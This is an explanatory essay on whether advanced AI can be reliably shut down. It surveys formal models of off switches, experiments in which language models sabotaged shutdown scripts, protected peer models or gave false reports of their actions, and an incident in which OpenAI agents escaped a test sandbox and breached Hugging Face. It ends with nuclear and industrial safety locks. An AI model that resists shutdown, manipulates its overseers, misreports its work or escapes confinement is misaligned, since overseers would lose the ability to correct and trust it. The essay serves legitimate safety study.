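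Engineers could also protect the button instead of changing the AI's preferences. Thornley points out that nobody needs to know the preferences of DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, because it can't prevent anyone from shutting it down. An independent verifier would aim to make a steward equally unable to prevent shutdown. Short of that, it could ensure that a steward would lose more by tampering than it would gain. In the example with scores of 10 and 1, the AI does worse by blocking if doing so takes more than 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 2.7 points off its score. If the task were worth 1,000 points, the loss would have to be about 300. So the more a steward believes it can achieve, the stronger its verifier has to be.

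### An AI that wants to stop

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get any work out of such an AI, people would put barriers between it and its shutdown button. They might lock the button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe once the AI has completed some tasks. If the AI secretly learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down instead of hacking something else, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

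Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. For example, an AI could count as shut down when its use of computing power falls below a set level. The goal of shutting down also has a natural end. An AI that wants a thousand paperclips may keep checking forever that it has made them, but one that has shut itself down can't do anything more.

Such an AI resembles the steward that scored 12 for shutting down and forged an order. If it ran its own verifier, it would have reason to accept a thief's forgery, an expired order or a typing error, as long as the message was an order to stop. It would then be unlikely to miss a real stop order, so the main danger would be false stops. An independent verifier would have to reject stop orders that the AI had forged.

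The AI could also misbehave until people sent a genuine shutdown order. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it would have this incentive, but they think people could recover from the result. If an AI that should draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its developers can let it shut down, adjust its surroundings and try again. They could also make misbehaving a worse route to shutdown than working by threatening to reduce the AI's computing power slowly, until it was almost off and unable to hurry the process.

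This is a reasonable answer for an AI that draws animals. But a steward could get itself switched off by threatening the water supply, and people might not get a second chance. Goldstein and Robinson leave open whether anyone could build adequate barriers for a superintelligence. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs mainly to test the development process, and giving deployed AIs some other goal.

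*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes a similar design with two nested sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak so that any AI with a dangerous ability can escape it and reach the shutdown button just outside. The outer one is as strong as possible. For example, to detect an AI that has gained unrestricted access to the internet, developers could set up a public website that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it.

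The paper is candid about how much could go wrong. If the AI's goal is to press the button, it may find a way to press it without shutting down, and then gather resources to make sure that the press counted. If its goal is to be off, it may choose a destructive method such as blowing up the world. The paper suggests making the goal "to press the button and thereby shut itself down". It also sketches a proof that this design would prevent dangerous AI, which needs four assumptions:

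- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers try out an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

The risk of dependence that the paper describes applies directly to a steward. An AI might fail for years to reach its shutdown button and succeed only after people had come to rely on it completely. A tripwire works only if the AI can set off the button without permission, but people who depend on a steward need a button that it can't set off. The design therefore seems better suited to a laboratory.

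An AI that wants to be shut down isn't necessarily corrigible in other ways. Goldstein and Robinson note that it may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal. An order to change the AI would still need a verifier that the AI doesn't run.

### Why an AI might defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that has a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. It formalizes the plan from Stuart Russell's group, in which an AI tries to satisfy people's preferences without being sure what they are. In the game, a robot is considering an action and doesn't know how good it would be for a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

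Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 30% chance that it is worth −20 (again, invented numbers). Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the right answer and chooses sensibly, she will allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Because such a human blocks only bad actions, deferring to her is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

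The result depends on the human being rational enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice some fixed share of the time. In the example above, deferring is better than acting unless she is wrong more than about 46% of the time. But if the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, with a 1% chance that it is worth −20, deferring is better only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. A superintelligent steward would be confident about many things, and few ministers are wrong that rarely. If the robot is certain, it should defer only to somebody who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive in important cases.

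The robot heeds the switch because a human's press is evidence of what the human wants. In the model, a shutdown caused by lightning would give it no such evidence. A robot that reasons this way also has grounds to check for itself who pressed the switch and what they knew, and to discount a press by an impostor or a badly informed official.

The human in this game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption. In one of their games, a human wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the deletion program is a legacy or a modern one, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs for both of them:

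| Her system | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks first. On version 1.0 she should refuse, because running the program would average −1. On version 2.0 she should agree, because running it would average +2. The overall average is 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy programs without asking and asks only about modern ones, which gives (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an AI that wants exactly what she wants, and knows she is perfectly rational, still does best by sometimes acting without asking her.

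This AI gains by not asking the human, and it doesn't need to deceive her. Garber and colleagues also cite Emmons and colleagues, who found that an AI in games of this kind can gain by tampering with what people observe. An AI that serves people faithfully might therefore still have reason to keep officials from using the switch or seeing the evidence.

If the AI can tell people everything it has observed, they can safely make the decision. But Garber and colleagues proved that in some games, the best strategy has the AI defer less often after the human gets more information, or after the two of them get a limited way to communicate. A superintelligent AI would observe far more than any person could read, so its reports would always be partial.

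### Obeying an order after shaping it

An AI system can prevent a needed shutdown by manipulating the people who would ask for it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) illustrates this with a future chatbot that aims to keep people talking for as long as possible. Half of its users benefit from the conversation (+1), half are worse off (−1), and stopping is worth 0. Without manipulation, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they would be better off without it. If it manipulates them, the users who benefit ask it to stop, and those who are worse off let it continue.

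| What the chatbot does | Users who benefit | Users who don't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone, then obeys | Keep talking, +1 | Stop, 0 | +½ |
| Manipulates them, then obeys | Stop, 0 | Keep talking, −1 | −½ |
| Manipulates them, then does the opposite of what they ask | Keep talking, +1 | Stop, 0 | +½ |

The chatbot that manipulates people and then obeys them carries out every request. Each request comes from the real user and arrives unaltered. Half of the users ask it to stop, the same share as when it leaves them alone. An inspector who saw only the requests and responses could not tell it apart from a chatbot that does not manipulate users, however many conversations he read.

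A steward could do the same to a government. Suppose it compiles the hospital figures that a health minister reads each morning, and an error in its medicine plan is killing patients. It records those deaths under another cause. The minister would have ordered a stop if he had known, but instead he signs an order extending the steward's powers. His key is genuine and the message is current and unaltered, so the order passes every possible cryptographic check and the machines carry it out, even though the steward's false records led him to sign it. If he had done nothing, the verifier would have had no message to check.

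Carey and Everitt's answer is a standard that they call shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- **Obedience.** The AI shuts down if people ask it to. This has to hold even for requests that nobody makes in practice.
- **Vigilance.** The AI ensures that people ask for a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting it continue would be worse for them than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the AI down would not leave people worse off than a neutral level, which the model sets at zero.

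An AI that meets all three conditions provably leaves people at or above the neutral level on average. Obedience has to cover hypothetical requests because otherwise an AI that persuaded everyone not to ask for a shutdown would count as perfectly obedient. Caution rules out an AI that makes itself so indispensable that sensible people never dare to switch it off. A steward that ran the hospitals would fail the caution condition unless somebody else could take over, so backup generators and trained staff matter as much as the signature check.

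Vigilance is the hardest of the three to secure. Carey and Everitt describe a procedure that would guarantee them all, but it requires a specification of what is truly good for people. They point out that anyone who could write that specification could build an AI to pursue it, and would need a shutdown order much less. As partial substitutes, they suggest AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan and tools for inspecting an AI's internals for signs of lying.

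An AI that is indifferent to the button may still manipulate its operator. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which an AI with the correction term obeys every request but manipulates its operator beforehand, because this raises its score when no shutdown request comes. The operator then sometimes fails to request a shutdown that he wants, and his average result is −¼, which is worse than if he had switched the AI off at the start. An AI using a later variant, causal indifference, behaves the same way in this case, although it avoids building machines that people can't stop.

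Even the full standard lets an AI influence people in some ways. An AI could cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power, as long as they were better off overall. It could also influence their mood, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown. An order to expand a steward's powers would need protection that this standard doesn't provide.

The chatbot that does the opposite of what people ask shows that people can get good results from an AI without controlling it. It serves its users as well as the honest chatbot does because it has worked out what is good for them. But if they come to care only about being obeyed, their average result falls to −1.

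### What the models assume about the button

The shutdown buttons in these models work reliably. In the model of Soares and colleagues, the AI always learns correctly whether somebody has pressed the button. In Thornley's, pressing it shuts the AI down immediately. These models don't include outsiders who steal a key, jam the channel or replay an old order, so they don't cover how to tell a genuine press from a forged one.

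The formal models also assume that orders come from a single issuer, or from several who agree. Thornley assumes that all humans want the same thing, and says in a footnote that this is false. A real government might split the power to stop a steward among ministers who disagree, and the steward could then lobby whichever minister was easiest to persuade. The off-switch games also assume that asking the human has no downside, and they cover only one decision. A steward would make millions of decisions a day and could plausibly complain that people were dying because it had to wait for answers.

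Formal models also simplify what "off" means. Soares and colleagues ask what an AI should do if it is told to shut down halfway through constructing a building. Halting the machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely might require part of the AI to keep running for days. Unless someone decides in advance which of these counts as obeying, nobody can confirm that the order took effect.

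The calculations also assume that developers can give an AI whatever goal they write down. But developers train today's language models by trial and error, and have to run experiments to find out how the models treat an off switch. Soares and colleagues said they didn't expect anyone to attach their button to a real machine, and that they studied it as a small model of the larger problem.

An independent verifier would remove some of the difficulty. Carey and Everitt's framework allows for a command that cuts the AI off whatever it decides, like pulling the plug on a robot, which guarantees obedience. But a plug wouldn't help the users of the chatbot that manipulates people and then obeys, because the plug would carry out the same distorted requests, and the users' average would still be −½. In Thornley's terms, the chance that the button is pressed depends on the people as well as the wiring,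 so a steward that can't touch the wiring may still be able to change that chance. People would need a source of information that the steward doesn't control, and none of these models covers how to build one.

Soares and colleagues would object to relying on restraint. They think it unwise to build an AI that wants to resist its creators but can't, because a smarter machine may find a way around limits that looked solid to the people who set them. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. This is a strong argument for continuing to look for a better goal to give the AI, but their own search didn't find one, and Carey and Everitt reported eight years later that no existing method worked across all the simple test cases. Until somebody finds such a goal, a verifier has to withstand a steward that may search for a flaw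 for as long as it runs.

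## Experiments in which language models could reach their own off switch

Researchers have given language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents, access to their own off switch and counted how often the models interfered with it.

### A maths quiz that ends early

Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, ran the best-known of these experiments and described it in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Palisade gave each model easy maths problems and control of a computer. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. The shutdown program was on that computer, so the model could tamper with it. A model that let the shutdown happen could not finish the problems.

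Palisade first gave the models instructions that didn't mention shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that OpenAI's codex-mini interfered in 30 runs out of 100, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3. When Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down, the Google and Anthropic models complied every time, but three OpenAI models still interfered in some runs.

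Small changes to the instruction had large effects. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when instructed to allow it whether or not the task was complete. This rate was higher than with no instruction, and Palisade attributes much of the increase to the instruction's placement. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize a developer's message over a user's, yet they interfered with shutdown more often when the instruction was in the developer's message, which Palisade could not explain. Rates also rose when Palisade warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, though it suspected that the models recognized this as fiction.

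The full study covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026). *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models in the user's message to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that this instruction took priority over all others cut Grok 4's rate to 2%.

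Palisade later tested the same idea with a robot dog in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026). A language model steered the dog around a room with a red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Telling the model to allow shutdown lowered the rate in simulation, but not to zero.

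### Self-preservation or an unfinished task

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), two researchers at Google DeepMind, argued instead that the models were given conflicting instructions, to finish the quiz and to accept the shutdown, with no clear priority between them. They built a similar test with a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if it went straight on to the step that shut it down. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

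| Instructions | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| The same, and complying takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the quiz is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked every time in 500 runs on o3 and o4-mini. No failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

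Gemini's written reasoning supported the explanation. In 89% of the failures that remained after the advance warning, it included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. The DeepMind researchers compare this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

A one-week outside project got similar results with o4-mini. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports that the model interfered with shutdown in 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's own tests. The model interfered in none of the 100 runs with wording modelled on DeepMind's.

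Palisade accepted much of this. Its researchers also thought the models were mostly trying to complete a task, and *Help keep AI under human control* attributes the behaviour to training methods that seem to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. But they pointed out that their own statement of priority had not eliminated the behaviour in every model. Confusion about priorities also doesn't explain why the models disobeyed more when the instruction came from the more authoritative source. And someone who tries enough wordings can probably find one that removes almost any single behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wordings and agreed that these worked less well than the wording they had written themselves. They took this as more evidence that the behaviour depends heavily on wording, and they didn't claim that their own wording would work elsewhere.

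Neither side thinks the quiz demonstrates a survival instinct. This is only partly reassuring for someone designing a verifier, because Gemini complied perfectly once it had finished its work, but a steward's work would never be finished, so every stop order would interrupt something. Instructing an AI to put stopping before everything else is also unsafe if it can't tell who sent the message, because a forger could then stop it too.

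### Decisions that agents make about themselves

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 6,944 simulated conversations in which a person hands an AI agent a decision about itself. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent must report a fault in its own dose checks, knowing that the report will get it deactivated. The study counts as self-preservation any attempt by an agent, for any reason, to stop, delay or undo a decision to shut down, replace, restrict or retrain it.

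Agents did this in 26.4% of conversations, and in 70% of those cases the step the person needed never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad. It includes protesting and then complying, and it includes giving a delegated decision back to the human, which many people would want an agent to do. Giving decisions back accounts for 43% of the cases from Claude Haiku 5.5, whose overall rate was 61%. But half of all the cases got the top severity score, which means the agent refused or defeated the outcome.

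In twelve of the scenarios, Zhang and colleagues changed one condition at a time. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, the share of conversations in which it blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. When the agent had to carry out the restriction or deletion itself, 30% of agents resisted, and 82% of those blocked it. When the restriction or deletion would go ahead unless somebody interfered, 35% resisted, but fewer than half of those blocked it. This favours systems that stop by default, such as those that need a new permit to keep running.

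The agents' statements matched their actions in only 43% of the self-preservation cases. In 35%, the agent promised to take a step but never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. An operator who read only the conversation would be like the crew at Three Mile Island, whose indicator light showed the command sent to a valve, not whether the valve had closed.

Some agents also treated a check differently when they were its target. In one scenario, a small version of a steward helping to build its own verifier, an agent labeled transcripts to train a lie detector for AIs. Its error rate on deceptive transcripts was 21% when the detector would monitor the agent itself and 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

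The signature-check experiments by Biyani and colleagues also suggest that agents may not reliably check stop requests themselves. On one set of command-line tasks, the agents called the stop request suspicious in 38.6% of the cases where they failed to stop. Most of these responses came from a single model, Qwen. The agents had a tool that could have shown whether the request was genuine, but few of them used it. Without the tool, in 77% of failures the agent kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so a log of refusals would have missed these cases.

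### Models that protect other models

If one AI has to report on another or shut it down, it matters whether the first AI will do so faithfully. Potter, Crispino and colleagues tested this with eight models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). In their scenarios, a model at a fictional company evaluated another AI's work or looked after its files, and doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. The model learned from company documents or its own notes how well the two had worked together, but nobody told it to protect its peer.

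*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that all eight models tested protected another AI model, their peer, at least some of the time, and more often if it had been cooperative. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 31% of trials when a peer was present and 1% when it was alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, which a human supervisor can at least respond to. It called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process.

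The highest figures may be unreliable. *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), an independent replication with five models, found the same tendency. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash in their original setup, their results also differed from those they had published, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

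When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose his job after a bad review, the models protected him about as much. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that agents resisted a cost cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary piece of software (64%) as when it would remove the agent itself (51%). These results count against the idea that AIs are loyal to their own kind. But a supervisor would still get a distorted report, and an AI that is reluctant to shut down anything useful may be especially reluctant to shut down a steward.

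Prompts may again explain part of the behaviour. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research from March 2026 in which scheming to avoid shutdown almost vanished once researchers removed language stressing the goal's importance from the prompts. Dawn Song, who led the peer study, told him that her team's prompts contained no such language.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking a very hard cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. They were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with one another. They got around both restrictions, largely to look for answers to the test.

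People learned of this late:

- **May 26:** An agent reached the internet during training. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July didn't know what it meant.
- **July 5–8:** OpenAI closed the routes it had found and rebuilt the affected service. By July 8 the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts.
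- **July 19:** An alert led OpenAI to investigate and to begin stopping the test runs. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

In this incident, the people entitled to give a stop order didn't know that they needed to. Early signs had reached one part of the company but not the people who could have acted on them. The agents hadn't refused an order to shut down, so this was a failure at an earlier stage than shutdown resistance. By the time OpenAI responded, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters and could have reached any verifier running on those machines.

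The agents were also careless about who had authority over them. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then told it to go ahead within six minutes. Neither agent had the authority to approve this. The incident prompted several of the shutdown bills covered in a later section.

### From a quiz to a steward

Thorstad doubts that much can be inferred about catastrophes from the Palisade results. The models did no significant harm by finishing a quiz, the study used one task, and the resistance that remained under clear instructions came mostly from Grok 4. He also argues that an AI with many goals, some of them about human welfare, would have reasons to accept shutdown in a catastrophe that it doesn't have in a quiz. This is a fair point about an AI that knows it is causing a catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about a steward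 that sincerely believes in a mistaken medicine plan.

The experiments also show no consistent trend with capability that could be extended to superintelligence. In Palisade's study, the three most capable models resisted most. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates and the smaller Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest. Larger Qwen models also tended to protect their peers less than smaller ones.

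A high rate of interference is more informative than a low one, because a model that recognizes a test may comply only for the test. Zhang and colleagues saved the reasoning of three models, and two of them identified almost every conversation as a test but still resisted. A rate of zero from a superintelligence would be little evidence that it would accept a real shutdown.

In July 2025, Palisade judged that current models posed no significant threat because they couldn't create and carry out long plans. A year later, OpenAI's agents sustained an unauthorized effort for days across several companies' systems. Those agents were still far from superintelligent, and the controls around them had already failed once that month.

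Most of these experiments also begin after somebody has decided to stop the AI. Biyani and colleagues point out that their tests would score an agent as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. The closest evidence on whether agents influence that decision comes from the *SurvAIval* scenarios in which agents evaluated themselves or advised on whether to keep them. In those scenarios, 65% of self-preservation cases were covert, for example a slanted recommendation, and automatic checks of the agents' logged actions caught only about a quarter of the covert cases.

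## Separate checks on orders in nuclear weapons, industrial plants and digital finance

In Palisade's quiz and several of the other experiments, the model could access the program that would stop it. Engineers usually put a separate check between other dangerous orders and their effects. American nuclear weapons have coded locks, chemical plants have emergency controllers separate from the ordinary ones, and companies that hold large sums of digital money require several people to sign for a big transfer. Hackers have attacked a plant's emergency controllers and a company's shared signatures, so there is some evidence about how separate checks fail in practice.

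### Locks inside the weapon

By the early 1960s, the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries, sometimes with very few Americans guarding them. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), the historian Alex Wellerstein explained that if two Americans held the keys to the missiles at a base in Turkey, anyone who knocked them out and took the keys would become a nuclear power. President Kennedy ordered that no weapon stay overseas without a lock, and the first locks were little more than combination locks. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, his administration wanted more assurance that nobody could use weapons shared with NATO allies without the president's consent.

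These locks are called permissive action links. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, describes a permissive action link as a device in or on a weapon system that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon until someone enters a particular code. Officials who don't have the weapon control the code, so the soldiers who hold the weapon need their permission to use it. The lock checks only the code, not who enters it or why.

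A thief could bypass a lock on the outside of a nuclear weapon by opening the casing. Designers therefore moved the locks deep inside, among the parts the weapon needs to work, so that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to reach them. Some weapons also have a system that detects attempts to reach their critical components and automatically damages or destroys those components, so a thief who attacks the lock is likely to end up with a weapon that doesn't work.

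As a further check, missile and bomber crews can't launch until they receive a code from higher command, which sends it once the president has authorized a launch. A crew that decided to start a war by itself wouldn't have the code.

The two-person rule requires at least two screened and certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized. In a missile bunker, both officers decode a launch order separately and compare the results, and they must turn their keys at the same time. This casts only one "launch vote", and a launch needs votes from two crews, according to an Air Force caption reproduced in *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (Wellerstein, 2017).

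These procedures haven't always been as secure as they sound. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that Bruce Blair, a missile officer in the 1970s who later studied nuclear command, had worked out how to launch the missiles in his charge without authorization, though he never tried.

### Always and never

People who work on nuclear weapons talk about the "always/never rule". A weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. The two requirements conflict, just as preventing missed stops conflicts with preventing false stops.

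Engineers can test the "always" half by sending crews practice orders. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes a 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which would carry out a launch. The instruction treats this half as the measurable probability that a crew receives a valid message and does everything necessary to commit its weapon.

The "never" half has much stricter limits. Before a weapon receives its arming signals, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, or one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. No test could confirm the first figure directly, because to show it with 95% confidence, engineers would have to watch about three billion weapons from assembly to retirement without an accidental detonation.

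Designers of nuclear weapons rely on a few parts whose behaviour they can analyse. A barrier blocks electricity from the components that set off the explosion, except through a pair of gates called strong links. Each gate opens only for its own pattern of long and short pulses, and a wrong pattern locks it. Designers choose the patterns so that lightning or static wouldn't produce them. One pattern stands for human intent, and the rules forbid storing it in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other typically comes from sensors that recognize the weapon's planned flight.

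Other parts, called weak links, must work for the weapon to detonate, and engineers design them to fail early. A fire hot enough to ruin a strong link will already have destroyed a weak link, so the weapon cannot detonate.

This comes close to meeting Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. But the one-in-a-billion figure covers only accidents, in which heat and electricity arrive more or less at random, and not attacks by an opponent who has studied the gate. The Department of Defense handles deliberate misuse separately, through locks, guards and mock attacks on its own sites, and its handbook sets no comparable probability for such misuse. Anyone who promised the same failure rate for a verifier facing a superintelligence would have to explain where the number came from.

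### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Major Harold Hering was training in California to become a missile launch officer. He told Radiolab that he was very satisfied with the checks on the launch crews but was troubled by a class discussion about striking first. He had heard a great deal about how the system would stop a rogue officer but nothing about how it would stop a rogue president.

After class, he asked the instructor about it, and the instructor told him to put the question in writing. He wrote that he might someday have to launch because of "an invalid, unlawful order". He said he would turn his key if ordered, but with a conflict of conscience, because he would be trusting blindly in one man's judgment, health and personality. According to Slate, he was asking how a launch officer could know that an order was lawful and came from a sane president.

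The Air Force removed Hering from the course about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know. "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being," he replied. He lost his promotion, flight pay and security clearance. After his appeals failed, the Air Force retired him and he became a truck driver.

To order a nuclear launch, the US president identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes unique to him, reportedly on a card that he carries, according to the Congressional Research Service. The codes can't show whether he was informed, sober or acting freely when he gave the order. He needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. William Perry, defence secretary in the 1990s, told Radiolab that the president could order a launch even if everybody in the room thought it was a bad idea.

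The military had a serious reason for not wanting launch officers to judge a launch order for themselves. Sonya McMullen, a former missile officer, argued that nuclear weapons prevent attacks only if enemies believe that a retaliation order will be obeyed. If hundreds of officers each weighed the president's reasons, nobody could count on them to obey. The head of Strategic Air Command complained that every time Hering promised to turn his key, he attached a personal condition, such as whether he thought the launch was morally necessary. Hering said this was false. He had wanted to hear that someone higher up checked the order, so that he wouldn't have to check it himself.

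The other reason is time. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the facts and decide. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system's designers built it for speed and decisiveness, not for debating the decision.

A US president's order to use nuclear weapons faces some informal checks. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, would join a conference to authenticate the order and make sure the president understood its consequences. Officers must refuse illegal orders, although the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. During President Nixon's last months in office, his defence secretary reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying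 out any unusual order from the White House.

Wellerstein thinks somebody would probably find a way around an obviously insane order. He worries more about a hasty or badly judged order that arrives in the correct format with the correct codes, and he doubts the military would stop it. Relying on officers to disobey, he writes, is "just hoping things will break in a way that would be convenient". The Defense Department screens and monitors the people who handle nuclear weapons, but he could find no similar screening for the president.

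A sane president can also act on bad information. The network that would carry his launch order also collects warnings of an attack and presents them to him. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. If a president had believed one and ordered a launch, the codes would have been valid and the weapons would have unlocked. An AI that ran the warning network could therefore bring about a genuine launch order without knowing any of the codes.

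Hering's question matters less for an order to stop an AI, because people can usually restart a machine they stopped by mistake, while nobody can recall a missile. It matters much more for an order that gives the AI new goals or wider powers. People would rarely need to decide on such an order within ten minutes, so doctors, judges or legislators could first assess the person giving it. The nuclear system gave up this kind of check for speed, but a government that controlled a steward wouldn't have to do so for every kind of order.

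### What happens when no valid code arrives

A nuclear weapon does nothing until it receives its code, but an AI carries on working until it receives a valid stop order. An opponent who wants to keep the AI running therefore only has to block that order.

| Event | Nuclear weapon | AI that runs until told to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A valid code or order arrives | Can be armed | Stops |
| The lock or verifier rejects the message | Stays inert | Keeps running |
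| Somebody jams the channel | Stays inert | Keeps running |
| Somebody wrecks the lock or verifier | Stays inert | Keeps running |

A thief with a stolen nuclear bomb has to enter a code that the lock accepts, and there may be only one. An AI that resists being stopped only has to keep the verifier from approving the order, which it can do by cutting a wire, losing a message or filling the verifier with errors. Most kinds of damage would therefore keep a bomb safe but let the AI keep running.

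Designers of a verifier can still learn from the locks by building the check into something that the machine can't work without. An AI could get rid of a verifier that is a separate box beside a data centre and keep running, but if electricity or computation has to pass through the verifier, destroying it also stops the AI. Designers could go further and make the AI stop unless valid messages keep arriving, which is the idea behind the chips in the next section.

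The comparison fails because a bomb that stays inert in peacetime inconveniences nobody. Its designers can have it stay off in almost every doubtful case, as long as it works when a real order comes. A steward would be useful every day, and hospitals might lose power if every blown fuse or late message stopped it. Its operators would therefore face constant pressure to loosen the check.

### A safety system that attackers could reach

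The Petro Rabigh complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast refines oil and makes petrochemicals. As in most such plants, one set of controllers runs the ordinary process and a separate set handles safety. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, the safety controllers watch for dangerous conditions, such as excessive heat or pressure, and halt the machinery or cut off the gas without waiting for a person. They are connected to the equipment so that the ordinary controllers cannot then keep the process going.

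The separation should prevent a single failure from both creating a danger and removing the protection against it. If a fault or a hacker drives up the pressure through the ordinary controllers, the safety controllers can still shut the plant down.

The safety controllers are supposed to have little or no connection to other networks, but Dragos found that plants often connect them more than they should, and sometimes more than the operators realize. Managers want the safety data for their reports, operators like to see everything on one screen, and engineers want to log in remotely from their office computers. Sharing a network also saves money on wiring and support. Each connection gives an intruder on the plant network another possible way to reach the safety system.

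Hackers had entered Petro Rabigh's office network by May 2017. E&E News reports that a badly configured firewall let them in, and that they could then move from the company's computers to the networks that housed the safety system. Investigators later found traffic between areas that the plant normally kept isolated.

The remaining barrier was a physical key switch on each safety controller, a Triconex model from the French company Schneider Electric. When the switch was set to "run", nobody could change the controller's program over the network. The hackers could overwrite only controllers whose switches were set to "program", and they compromised at least six. Leaving the switch at "program" presumably saves engineers a walk to the cabinet, but it removed a protection that the hackers could not have disabled remotely.

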